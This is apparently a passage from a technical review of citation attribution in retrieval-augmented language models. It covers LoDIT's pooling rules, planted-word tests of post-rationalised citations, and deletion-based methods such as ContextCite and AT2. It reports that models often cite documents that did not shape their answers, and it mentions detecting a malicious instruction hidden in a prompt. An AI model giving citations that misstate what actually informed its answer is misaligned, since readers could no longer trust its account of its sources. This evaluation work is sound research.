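The proportion rule beat the maximum in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 13 points. It beat the mean in seven of the nine, by 0.3 to 3.1 points. The mean did better on ASQA with sentences marked, by 0.07 points, and on ELI5 with words marked, by 0.85 points.

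Differences of this size are hard to interpret because the two results tables differ. The ablation gives the proportion rule 39.39 on QAMPARI with sentences marked, but the main results give 42.27 for what should be the same system. With words marked, the figures for ASQA are 68.05 and 66.44. All six scores for these two kinds of marking differ between the tables, by 0.3 to 2.9 points, which is about as much as the gap between the proportion rule and the mean. The mean scores higher in the same two cases with either set of figures. For whole-document marking, the tables match almost exactly, and the proportion rule beat the mean by 1.6 to 2.1 points.

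A threshold of 3 that suits the proportion rule would be too low for the maximum, which is prone to false alarms in long statements, as it was for probes in long prompts. If an irrelevant document passed the threshold on 5% of tokens at random, then in a 20-token statement it would pass on at least one token 64% of the time, but almost never on 16 or more. A fair comparison therefore requires the best threshold for each rule. Albarede and colleagues do use separate thresholds for the maximum and the mean, but if these were poorly chosen, the proportion rule would look better than it is.

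Their formula for the maximum is also ambiguous. It can be read as making only the highest-scoring document at each token eligible for a citation. In the example with four documents, this version would never cite C, because A scores higher on all eight tokens.

The training matters much more than any of the rules. Without it, the version with whole documents marked loses 16 to 22 points. Some of that loss may come from worse answers rather than worse citations. An untrained model that received the marked documents got a TRUST score of 26.40 on QAMPARI, close to the 25.13 of the version with original logits. That version may therefore also lack the training in answering questions.

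Applying the targets to logits also matters. When Albarede and colleagues trained the labels' probabilities instead, the TRUST scores were 6 to 9 points lower, at 62.01 on ASQA, 39.44 on QAMPARI and 43.18 on ELI5. One likely reason is that probabilities must add up to one, so raising a label's probability takes probability away from the next word of the answer. A label's logit, however, can rise from 2 to 4 with almost no effect on that word.

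### Why the required share hardly matters

One might expect a rule based on a share of tokens to depend heavily on the share. It barely does. These are the TRUST scores with whole documents marked:

| Questions | Share of 0.25 | Share of 0.5 | Share of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 69.19 | 69.85 | 70.86 |
| QAMPARI | 46.01 | 46.78 | 47.63 |
| ELI5 | 48.14 | 49.16 | 48.94 |

Tripling the share changes the scores by less than two points, and on ELI5 a share of 0.5 did slightly better than 0.75.

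Albarede and colleagues take this as a sign that LoDIT is confident. In their view, the model gives high logits to the same labels at every token of a statement, so it makes no difference whether the rule requires 25% or 75% of the tokens. That is probably an accurate description of the scores, but the model's training could explain their evenness more simply, without assuming that the model is sure about its sources.

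The target $t_k$ does not depend on the token. If the reference answer cites document 1 for a statement, the target for document 1 is 4 at every token of that statement, including "the" and the final full stop. A model that learned this perfectly would give document $k$ a score of $t_k$ at every token of the statement, so its highest, lowest and mean scores would all equal $t_k$. With a threshold of 3, every rule in the four-document example and every value of $\lambda$ below 1 would then cite the same documents, so the rules can give different citations only where the model's scores differ from the targets.

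This affects what a reader can infer from a score at a single token. In the answer "Berlin, since 1990" from the previous section, document 1 names the capital and document 2 gives the year of reunification. A reference answer would cite both, so training pushes the score of document 2 towards 4 at "Berlin", although document 2 contributes only the year. Highlighting the answer tokens where document 2 scores above 3 would therefore highlight the whole statement.

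Without these even scores, a share of 0.75 would probably be a poor choice. Suppose the answer has four tokens, "Berlin", the comma, "since" and "1990", and a different method gives high scores only where a document supplies the fact. Document 1 passes the threshold only on "Berlin", and document 2 only on "1990". The rule requires all four tokens, so it would cite neither document, while taking the maximum score would cite both. A high share suits LoDIT because its training spreads each document's credit over the entire statement.

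One could test this explanation fairly easily by measuring how much a document's scores vary within a statement, or by training the model with separate targets for the parts of a statement that come from different documents. If $\lambda$ began to matter after such training, the even targets would be the reason it hadn't before.

The paper gives two accounts of how the researchers chose 0.75. According to one passage, they compared the three shares on the validation part of Hagrid, using the average of the refusal and citation scores. A later passage says they optimised the share on the Trust-Align test set. Choosing a setting on the test questions would make the reported results somewhat too favourable. For the share itself, the effect can't be large, because using 0.5 would have lowered the results by at most about one point. The publication list of the first author, Lucas Albarede, contains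 only the August 2025 preprint, so there seems to be no later version that settles this or explains why the tables differ.

### When a few tokens hold all the evidence

The choice of pooling rule matters much more when nothing forces the scores to be even. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* for training documents, where the task is to find which documents taught a model a certain fact. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on invented facts, such as a newly named function always returning the same value. Only the documents that state a fact can have taught it to the model, so the correct attributions are known.

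Their methods give each token of a training document a score, based on how well the gradient at that token matches the gradient for the answer. The usual next step is to average the scores over the document. Yu and colleagues found that only a few tokens carry the evidence and that averaging their scores with the rest obscures it. In one test, each fact appeared in 50 documents, and the training data also contained misleading documents that imitated the wording of the test questions. The table shows what share of the 50 correct documents the simplest gradient method ranked among its top 50.

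| | Average of all tokens | Average of the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual gradients | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Corrected gradients | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The correction is needed because the usual gradient almost vanishes at tokens that the model already predicts well. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a token, the two gradients are related by

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{corrected}}$$

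At $p = 0.99$, the usual gradient is a hundred times smaller than the corrected one. A model that has learned a fact well is very confident when it predicts the token that states the fact, so the most informative token can get one of the lowest scores. Keeping only the top 10 tokens then helps only a little, because the right tokens aren't among them. Across several methods and versions of the data, correcting the gradient and keeping the top 10 tokens together raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

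These scores are for the tokens of a document, while LoDIT's are for the tokens of an answer, but the arithmetic of pooling is the same. If only ten of a document's 100 tokens have high scores, a rule that requires high scores for 75% of the tokens will reject the document. The top-k mean works well here because the evidence is concentrated in a few tokens, whereas the proportion rule works for LoDIT because training has spread the evidence across the answer.

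## Documents that are cited but did not influence the answer

When LoDIT cites a document, a reader may conclude that the model relied on it. The rule only establishes that the document's score passed 3 on more than 75% of the statement's tokens. To get from there to reliance, one has to assume three more things:

1. A high score at a token means that the document influenced that token.
2. A document that influenced most of a statement's tokens also influenced the fact in the statement.
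3. A document that influenced the fact did so through the information it contains.

Even if the scores measured influence perfectly, a document could influence most of an answer's tokens without influencing the fact the answer states. Suppose a travel guide in the prompt begins "The capital of Germany is a popular destination". It may make the first five tokens of "The capital of Germany is Berlin" more probable and have no effect on "Berlin". The guide would then have influenced five of the six tokens, or 83%, which is enough for a citation.

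A document can also influence the answer without informing the model, as the nightlife document did when its mention of Berlin tipped an undecided model towards that name. One way to check is to edit the document. Wallat and colleagues propose that if a citation is faithful, altering the relevant information should change either the answer or the way the model reaches it. If document 1 is edited to name Bonn as the capital and the model answers "Bonn", it very probably took the answer from that sentence. If it still answers "Berlin", the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have relied on the document before the edit and answered from memory only when the two disagreed.

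### LoDIT's causal claim

The assumption that a high score means influence is the least secure of the three. In *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*, Albarede and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the model causally relied on the document, and they say their scores capture this influence. But none of the training targets depends on whether a document influenced the answer. They also state that their citation metric tests only whether the cited document is in the prompt and supports the statement.

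Two made-up questions show what the training leaves out. In both, the reference answer cites document 1:

| | Probability of the answer with document 1 | Without it | Drop in log-probability | Target for document 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model knows the fact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 4 |
| The model doesn't know it | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 | 4 |

A model that learned its targets perfectly would give document 1 the same score in both cases.

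The document's text does affect its own score. Since the labels are random, the model has to read the documents to know which one should get a high logit. But an effect on the label isn't an effect on the answer. If $h$ is the model's final vector before it writes a token, the logit of any token $v$ is $u_v \cdot h$, where $u_v$ is a list of learned weights for that token. Suppose someone replaces the text of document 1, labelled "AA", and this changes $h$ by $\delta$. The two logits then change by

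$$u_{\text{AA}} \cdot \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_{\text{Berlin}} \cdot \delta$$

The logit of "AA" can fall sharply while the logit of "Berlin" barely moves.

There is still a reasonable case for LoDIT. Its scores come from the same vector that produces the answer token, which isn't available to a program that searches for a supporting passage afterwards. LoDIT also scores each document separately, while MIRAGE's first step removes all the documents at once. Finally, LoDIT's training rewards answers that the documents support and refusals when they don't contain the answer, which may lead the model to use the documents when it answers. If it learned to do so consistently, the supporting document would usually influence the answer too.

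This is plausible, but testing it would require deleting each document in turn and checking whether deleting the high-scoring ones causes the largest drops in the answer's probability. Albarede and colleagues run a comparison that involves removal, but it tests something else.

### Why the removal variant scored lower

Their variant, "ablate – repeat", replaces each contribution score with a difference between two runs of the model. For the label of document $k$ at token $j$, the published formula is

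$$c_{jk} = \log p(\text{label}_k \mid \text{question, earlier answer}) - \log p(\text{label}_k \mid \text{question, earlier answer, documents})$$

| Version | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoDIT | 70.86 | 47.63 | 48.94 |
| Original logits, without training or removal | 55.13 | 25.13 | 30.01 |
| Ablate – repeat | 50.36 | 26.53 | 29.99 |

These are TRUST scores. The variant also took almost twice as long per question on ASQA, at 771 milliseconds against 403. Albarede and colleagues conclude that removal gives worse attributions and is slower.

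Removal is slow, but the scores don't show that it measures influence less accurately. The formula removes all the documents at once and measures the probability of the label instead of the answer, so it isn't the removal test. As printed, it also gives a document a positive score when the documents make its label less probable, so the two terms are probably in the wrong order. The variant's results are so close to those of the original logits that it probably used the untrained model too. If so, much of the 20-point gap on ASQA comes from LoDIT's training, including its training in answering and refusing.

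A perfect measure of influence would lose points here too, as in the comparison of MIRAGE with human annotators. If a model makes 100 correct statements, each with one supporting document in the prompt, but writes 30 of them from memory, a perfect measure gives citations only for the 70 it took from the documents, so its citation recall is 70%. A method that always finds the supporting document gets 100%, although 30 of its citations are to documents that had no effect. LoDIT refuses to answer when it finds nothing to cite, so with a perfect measure it would also refuse to give correct answers that came from memory, and lose points for those.

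### Testing citations with planted words

The experiments on post-rationalisation concern citations that a model writes itself. Wallat and colleagues start from the principle that adding irrelevant text shouldn't change a citation if the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer questions from documents and cite them.

The model answered questions from Natural Questions, using five retrieved passages for each. The researchers took a statement for which the model had cited a document, usually two to four tokens long, and appended the statement to another document. For example, they might add "Emperor penguin" to the end of a passage that didn't support the original claim. They then ran the model again and checked whether it now cited the altered document for that statement.

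| Document that received the words | Test cases | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Cited for something else in the answer | 829 | 55% |

The new answer contained the old statement in only 63–70% of cases, and the 12% counts only those (116 of 936).

Wallat and colleagues summarise this by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is more than the experiment shows. The 57% is how often the model cited a document after they had added the right words to it, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one statement, so it may have kept the original citation and added the altered document. The researchers acknowledge that they also assume the added words don't change how the model arrives at its answer, and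 suggest examining its internal states to check.

### A control, and one citation in seven

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They planted the four consecutive words from the sentence that had the most characters. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the passage about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger passage was still in the prompt.

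They also measured how often the model would have cited the document anyway, and subtracted that:

$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cited} \mid \text{words planted}) - P(\text{cited} \mid \text{no words planted})$$

For a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, the second term is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model produces its original answer again because it always picks the most probable token.

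The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these passages somewhere in the new answer in 79–90% of cases. Without the planted words the figure was 100%, because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited, so the 79–90% is not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. For citations on the matching sentence alone, the planted words had an effect of 11–20 percentage points.

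The main results are for retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited. The table gives the percentage of statements for which each model switched to the passage with the planted words. The first three question sets use Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web pages.

| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | Hagrid | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
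| Search-R1 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| ReSearch | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| R-Search | 14.7 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan describe this as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. For the original Qwen model, the total across the three sets is 145 out of 1,123 (12.9%), closer to one in eight.

The other three models started as the same Qwen model and were then trained with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers. None of them improved measurably. The only statistically significant change was a 3.0-point worsening for R-Search on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven points, so smaller improvements remain possible. The result makes sense because the reward doesn't depend on which passage the model cites. But these models had learned to run their own searches, and here they had to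 answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 also declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the models didn't all give citations for the same questions.

The planting test doesn't directly measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The model may well have used the Ledger passage in its first answer, in which case only the new citation was unfaithful. The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that answered everything from memory and then carefully cited the best supporting passage would never cite the altered one, even though none of the passages it cited had influenced its answer. Khan and Bhuyan mention another explanation for the flagged cases. The altered passage does contain some of the statement's words, so the model may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They didn't check a sample by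 hand to see how often this happened.

Both experiments show that a few matching words can determine which document a model cites. This is consistent with the work of van Dort and Heuss, who traced a reliance on matching names to a set of attention heads and feed-forward layers in Llama 3.1.

### Why the two rates differ

On Natural Questions, the rate for relevant but uncited passages was 57% in Wallat and colleagues' study and 14% in Khan and Bhuyan's. Part of the gap arises because the first study counted only cases where the old statement reappeared, while the second counted every case. If none of the excluded cases would have led to a citation, the 57% becomes 36–40% of all cases, which is still far above 14%.

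For random documents, the same adjustment removes the gap. The 116 citations are 8.6% of all 1,344 cases, compared with 10.8% for Qwen. So the two models responded similarly to planted words in an unrelated document, and the large difference appears only when the document is on the right topic.

The citation rules are a likely reason for the difference. Command R+ could add a plausible document to its list, but Qwen could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original. The choice of passages probably contributed too. Command R+ had selected the documents as relevant but not cited them, while Khan and Bhuyan used any uncited passage that a keyword search had returned. The planted words also differed. Command R+ marks the exact words each citation belongs to, so Wallat and colleagues could plant a complete name or phrase. Khan and Bhuyan chose four words by length, which can produce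 a fragment such as "Heath Ledger plays the". Because the models also differ in size and training, the two studies can't show how much each of these differences mattered.

### Fitting a model to many deletions

ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, measures the effects of deleting parts of the context, regardless of what the model cites. It divides the context into sources, usually sentences, and deletes a random selection of them, half on average. It then runs the model to compute the probability of the original answer given the remaining sources, and repeats this with other random selections.

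Let $v_i$ be 1 if source $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and let $f(v)$ be the probability of the original answer given the remaining sources. ContextCite fits a linear model to the results:

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of the answer, which can take any value, unlike a probability. The weight $w_i$ is source $i$'s contribution score. It estimates how much the log-odds fall when that source is missing, across many selections of the other sources.

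Estimating weights for 98 sentences normally takes at least 98 runs. ContextCite needs only 32 because most sentences have almost no effect on a given statement. It uses LASSO, a fitting method that adds a penalty of $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$ to push most weights to exactly zero. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that affect the statement, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

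In one example, Llama 3 70B answered that Steven Wilson had worked with King Crimson and released the solo album *Grace for Drowning* in 2011. The sentence with the album's release date scored 7.96, the one listing King Crimson among his collaborators scored 5.17, and the one introducing the album scored 4.88.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate such scores in two ways. First, they remove the top $k$ sources together, with $k$ set to 1, 3 or 5. Second, they compute the linear datamodeling score on a new set of random deletions. For each deletion, they add up the weights of the remaining sources, and the score is the rank correlation between these totals and the actual probabilities. A score of 1 means that the weights rank all the deletions correctly.

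The tests of ContextCite used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat average attention, gradients, text similarity and deleting one source at a time. Average attention came close with Llama 3 8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. When a malicious instruction hidden in the context was the known cause of the output, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

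ContextCite can give a low score to a passage that states a fact the model already knows. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that users may find this unintuitive, but a method for finding citations without influence should behave this way. They also checked for support as well as influence by giving Llama 3 8B only the top-scoring sources and asking whether its answer followed from them. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than asking the same question with the whole context.

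### Predicting the effect of deletion from attention

Running the model 32 extra times for every answer is expensive. AT2, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues presented in 2025, does the deletions in advance and learns to predict their effects from attention weights. For a statement and a source $s$, let $A_{\ell h}(s)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the tokens of $s$, averaged over the statement's tokens. The source's score is

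$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

If every $\theta_{\ell h}$ were equal, this would be the plain average of attention across heads. AT2 instead learns one coefficient per head from 2,000 training examples with 32 random deletions each. It adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the total score of the remaining sources and the log-odds of the answer.

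Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite would use on 2,000 answers. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as a single run. With Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, AT2 did about as well as using many deletions to fit a separate linear model to each example. It consistently beat average attention and gradients. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

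In one test, Phi-3.5-mini listed three field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards from a report on a football game. AT2 gave high scores to tokens related to the kicks, while average attention gave its highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

AT2 scores a new answer without deleting anything, so its scores are predictions and can be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that attention helps to form the probabilities of all possible next tokens, including those the model doesn't write. If "Berlin" and "Bonn" are both likely, the model may attend to a document that supports "Bonn", and AT2 may then credit that document with the answer "Berlin". Running the model once more without the document would reveal the mistake, because the probability of "Berlin" would rise.

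### Does deletion create unusual inputs?

All these methods treat a fall in the answer's probability as a sign that the model used the deleted text. But a context with half its sentences missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the probability may fall because the text no longer makes sense. Deletion can also change what the remaining text means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie, so the answer to "Who visits San Francisco?" changes even though the deleted sentence doesn't mention that city.

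The objection to deletion is much weaker when whole documents are deleted. Retrieved passages are usually independent of each other, so a prompt with four passages looks as normal as one with five. Because citations name documents, deleting whole documents is the relevant kind of deletion for checking them.

One can also estimate the disturbance that deletion itself causes by deleting something irrelevant. In the removal test by Ding and colleagues, deleting a random passage caused only about an eighth of the drop caused by deleting the passage their best method had picked, so this disturbance can explain only a small part of the larger drop.

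Correct predictions on new random deletions don't answer the objection that missing text confuses the model, because those contexts are just as fragmented as the ones used for fitting. A better test is to shorten the context and let the model answer again. Llama 3 8B answered questions from two datasets more accurately with only the top-scoring sources from ContextCite than with the full context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the same with AT2 on 4,000 questions. If missing text mainly confused the models, their answers should have got worse.

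AT2's training blocks attention to tokens instead of deleting them. This leaves the other tokens where they were, but "he" can still end up referring to John, and such gaps don't normally occur in the model's training either. Replacing "Berlin" with "Bonn" in document 1 keeps the passage fluent but makes it contradict what the model learned in training. The planting experiments also use unusual inputs, since few real passages end with four stray words, and Khan and Bhuyan always put them at the end.

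If a model has learned to refuse when the documents lack the answer, as LoDIT's has, deleting the only supporting document may make it refuse. The probability of the whole answer then drops sharply, even if the model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The document influenced whether the model answered, but not necessarily which city it named. To measure the effect on the choice of city, one can keep the words "The capital of Germany is" fixed and measure how the deletion changes the probability of "Berlin" relative to "Bonn".

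## Inputs that mattered but are missed

An attribution can also leave out an input that influenced the output. This happens easily when another input can take its place. In the film review "slow start but superb acting and moving finale", the praise filter gave "superb" 4.0, "moving" 3.8 and "finale" 0.6, and max pooling kept the 4.0. Deleting "superb" only lowers the maximum to 3.8, and deleting "moving" doesn't lower it, but deleting both lowers it to 0.6.

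### Dividing the credit for a maximum

There are several ways to credit the three words for the 4.0:

| | superb | moving | finale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Single removals | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides what a group earns among its members. Add the words one at a time in a random order, and note how much each one raises the maximum when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average increase over all possible orders. If $v(S)$ is the highest score among the words in a set $S$, or zero if the set is empty, and $n$ is the number of words, then

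$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that the words in $S$, and no others, arrive before word $i$. Three words can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | superb adds | moving adds | finale adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb, moving, finale | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| superb, finale, moving | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| moving, superb, finale | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
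| moving, finale, superb | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| finale, superb, moving | 3.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| finale, moving, superb | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| **Average** | **2.0** | **1.8** | **0.2** |

The other five words score zero or less, so they never raise the maximum and get no credit.

A shortcut comes from the airport game, which Littlechild and Owen introduced in 1973. A runway has to be long enough for the largest plane, so its cost is a maximum too. All planes split the cost of the first stretch, and only the planes that need a longer runway split the cost of the next. In the review, all three words split the first 0.6 and get 0.2 each. "Superb" and "moving" split the next 3.2 and get 1.6 each, and "superb" alone gets the last 0.2. This gives the Shapley values because the first word to arrive that reaches a given stretch adds it, and every word that reaches it is equally likely to come first. With the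 scores sorted from lowest to highest and $v_0 = 0$,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{r=1}^{i} \frac{v_r - v_{r-1}}{n-r+1}$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe a method for crediting a maximum that takes on the order of $n^2$ steps instead of $n2^n$. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, reduce this to $n \log n$ by sorting the scores and making one pass through them. Lundberg and Lee also show that Shapley values are the only attributions that add up to the output (apart from a fixed baseline), are zero for absent inputs, and never fall for an input when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before.

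Winner takes all is the right choice for finding which word supplied the number the network passed on. Single removals show the effect of deleting one word. Shapley values show how to share the credit among words that can replace each other, but they don't predict the effect of any particular deletion. "Moving" has a Shapley value of 1.8, yet deleting it alone changes nothing. "Superb" and "moving" have a combined value of 3.8, but deleting both lowers the output by 3.4.

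Shapley values don't solve the problem for a fixed cutoff either. If ten redundant documents each score 4.0, each gets a Shapley value of 0.4, so a cutoff of 1 would leave the answer without a citation.

### Facts that appear more than once

Documents often state the same fact in several places. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, searched long PDF files for every statement of the fact needed to answer each question. In one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had a copy of the fact outside the place that the benchmark marks as the evidence. A language model identified the copies, and human reviewers who checked a sample found that it had missed some, so the true share may be closer to a third. For financial reports, which give the same figure in several statements, the share was 54%.

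For facts that did have copies, they then covered the relevant text with grey boxes and asked the models again. The table includes only questions the model had answered correctly before.

| Model | Questions | Still correct with the marked evidence covered | Still correct with every copy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
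| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

For 41–56% of these answers, covering only the marked evidence did no harm, but covering every copy of the fact did. A removal test on the marked evidence alone would suggest that these answers didn't depend on the fact. The samples are small, but covering random lines of the same total area changed only 4–10% of answers, so the boxes can't explain the result.

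Yuan and colleagues point out that covering every copy of a fact shows that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read.

Fitting a model to many random deletions, as ContextCite does, helps only partly. When a fact had copies, the marked evidence got about a third of its usual score, and its average rank among the text blocks fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The copies' scores added up to about what a single block normally gets. This makes sense because deleting one of two interchangeable copies matters only when the other is also missing, which is the case in about half of the random contexts.

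A better remedy is to find the copies and cover them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact, search for other blocks that state it, and cover them all. This closed 78% of the gap between covering only the marked evidence and covering every known copy. Covering every block that contained the key number or phrase removed the answer more often, but it covered three times the area, and most of the added blocks weren't copies.

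In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) deliberately duplicated passages in the prompt. Qwen-3 8B answered 58.5% of 200 questions correctly. Removing one passage, usually one listed as used in the model's output, cut this to 28.5%, while adding a second copy of the passage left it at 58.5%. Deleting one of the two copies would restore the original prompt and leave accuracy at 58.5%. A removal test would therefore give each copy a score of about zero, although the passage accounts for about half of the correct answers.

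The model's memory can hold another copy of the information in a passage, and that copy can't be deleted from the input. Abbas and colleagues tested whether deletion scores can distinguish statements drawn from the documents from those drawn from memory. Deleting one passage gave an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, where guessing gives 0.5. Deleting the whole context gave 0.619 to 0.751. ContextCite, with 64 random deletions per statement, reached only 0.507 on the one model they tried, so more deletions didn't help.

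### A document that supplies only the date

Suppose an answer contains the statement "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989." The statement has eight tokens, counting the year and the full stop as one each. Document 2 is the only source for the year. Removing it lowers the probability of "1989" from 0.9 to 0.1, but the document's contribution score passes the threshold only on that token.

A proportion rule with a share of 0.75 requires at least seven passing tokens, so it drops document 2. Shares of 0.5 and 0.25 also drop it. The rule keeps a document that matters on a single token only if the share is below $1/n$, which is 0.125 here. A maximum or union rule keeps document 2.

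But the maximum also keeps document B from the earlier worked example, which, like the document with the date, passed on one token out of eight. If that token was "in", B shouldn't get a citation. A rule that only counts passing tokens can't separate the two documents, and neither can the maximum if their highest scores are equal. The maximum also cites more irrelevant documents by chance, since one high-scoring token is enough.

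What is missing is information about which tokens state the fact. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, let the user choose those tokens, such as a year, a name or a number. Their method works as follows:

1. Store every token in the documents together with a vector for the words before it.
2. Compare the question and the answer up to "1989" with the stored vectors, and find the closest match.
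3. Predict that the next token is the one stored with that match.
4. Compute how much each stored token contributes to a correct prediction, as a Shapley value.

In step 4, $v(S)$ is 1 if the closest match within $S$ is followed by "1989", and 0 otherwise. If the two closest matches are both followed by "1989" and no others are, each gets half the credit. Adding the values over a passage, or over several answer tokens, gives a score for longer stretches of text.

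With Llama 3.1 8B, TokenShapley found the right passage for 92.5% of the marked phrases in QuoteSum, compared with 83.9% for an older method that compares the language model's internal vectors. On a second set of 197 examples, the figures were 82.2% and 70.8%. The lead on QuoteSum may be smaller than it looks. With Mistral 7B, TokenShapley scored 92.2%. Xiao and colleagues got 80.7% for the older method, but its developers had reported 89.95%.

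The method needs little compute because it uses only one neighbour, so the work grows in proportion to the number of document tokens. The stored vectors take up about 100 kilobytes per question. But the Shapley values describe the nearest-neighbour predictor, not the language model that wrote the answer. In a removal test on news summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the sentences that TokenShapley ranked highest lowered the log-probability by 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 deletions. Also, a stored token can get positive credit only if it is identical to the answer token, so a document that gives the date in other words gets none for "1989".

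### How many documents a statement can cite

The proportion rule has a further problem when an answer combines two documents. Suppose each token passes the threshold for at most one document, and let $c_k$ be the number of tokens on which document $k$ passes. In a statement of $n$ tokens, these counts add up to at most $n$. If the rule cited two documents with a required share of $\lambda$, then

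$$c_1 + c_2 > 2\lambda n \ge n \qquad \text{for } \lambda \ge 0.5$$

which is impossible. A share of 0.5 or more therefore allows at most one citation per statement.

If a token can pass for several documents, two documents can both be cited, but only if many tokens pass for both. At least $c_1 + c_2 - n$ tokens must do so, which is more than $(2\lambda - 1)n$. At a share of $\lambda = 0.75$, that is more than half of the tokens.

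Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, use an example that shows what this means in practice. One document states that Alice is taller than Bob, another that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the model answers "Alice is taller than Charlie". The rule needs four of these five tokens. Say document 1 passes on "Alice" and document 2 on "Charlie". The result then depends on the three words in between:

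| "is taller than" passes for | Document 1 | Document 2 | Cited at a share of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both documents | 4 tokens | 4 tokens | both |
| document 1 only | 4 tokens | 1 token | document 1 |
| neither document | 1 token | 1 token | none |

The answer requires both documents in every row, but the citations depend on words that don't indicate who is taller. LoDIT can cite both because its training raises the scores of all cited documents at every token. If a method's scores follow the evidence token by token, splitting an answer into shorter statements can help when each document supplies a separate fact, but this comparison can't be split.

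A maximum rule would cite both documents in all three rows, but it can miss a document that supplies none of the answer's words. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require two paragraphs. One asks which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. A paragraph about the film identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a paragraph about Temple gives the position. TokenShapley could not give the film paragraph positive credit for any answer word missing from that paragraph. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) reports that in 502 of 700 HotpotQA questions, only one of the required paragraphs contains the answer.

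### Telling joint evidence from copies

Removal handles joint evidence well, since deleting either document about Alice, Bob and Charlie breaks the argument. It fails on copies, as shown above. Giving the model one document at a time has the opposite strengths. The table shows the scores of two documents when the output's probability is 1 if the model has what it needs and 0 otherwise:

| Method | Both documents are needed | Either document is enough |
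|---|---|---|
| Delete one document | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Give the model one document alone | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Shapley values identify both documents in either case, but they are the same in both columns, so they can't distinguish the two cases. Doing so requires comparing the deletion scores with the scores for single documents.

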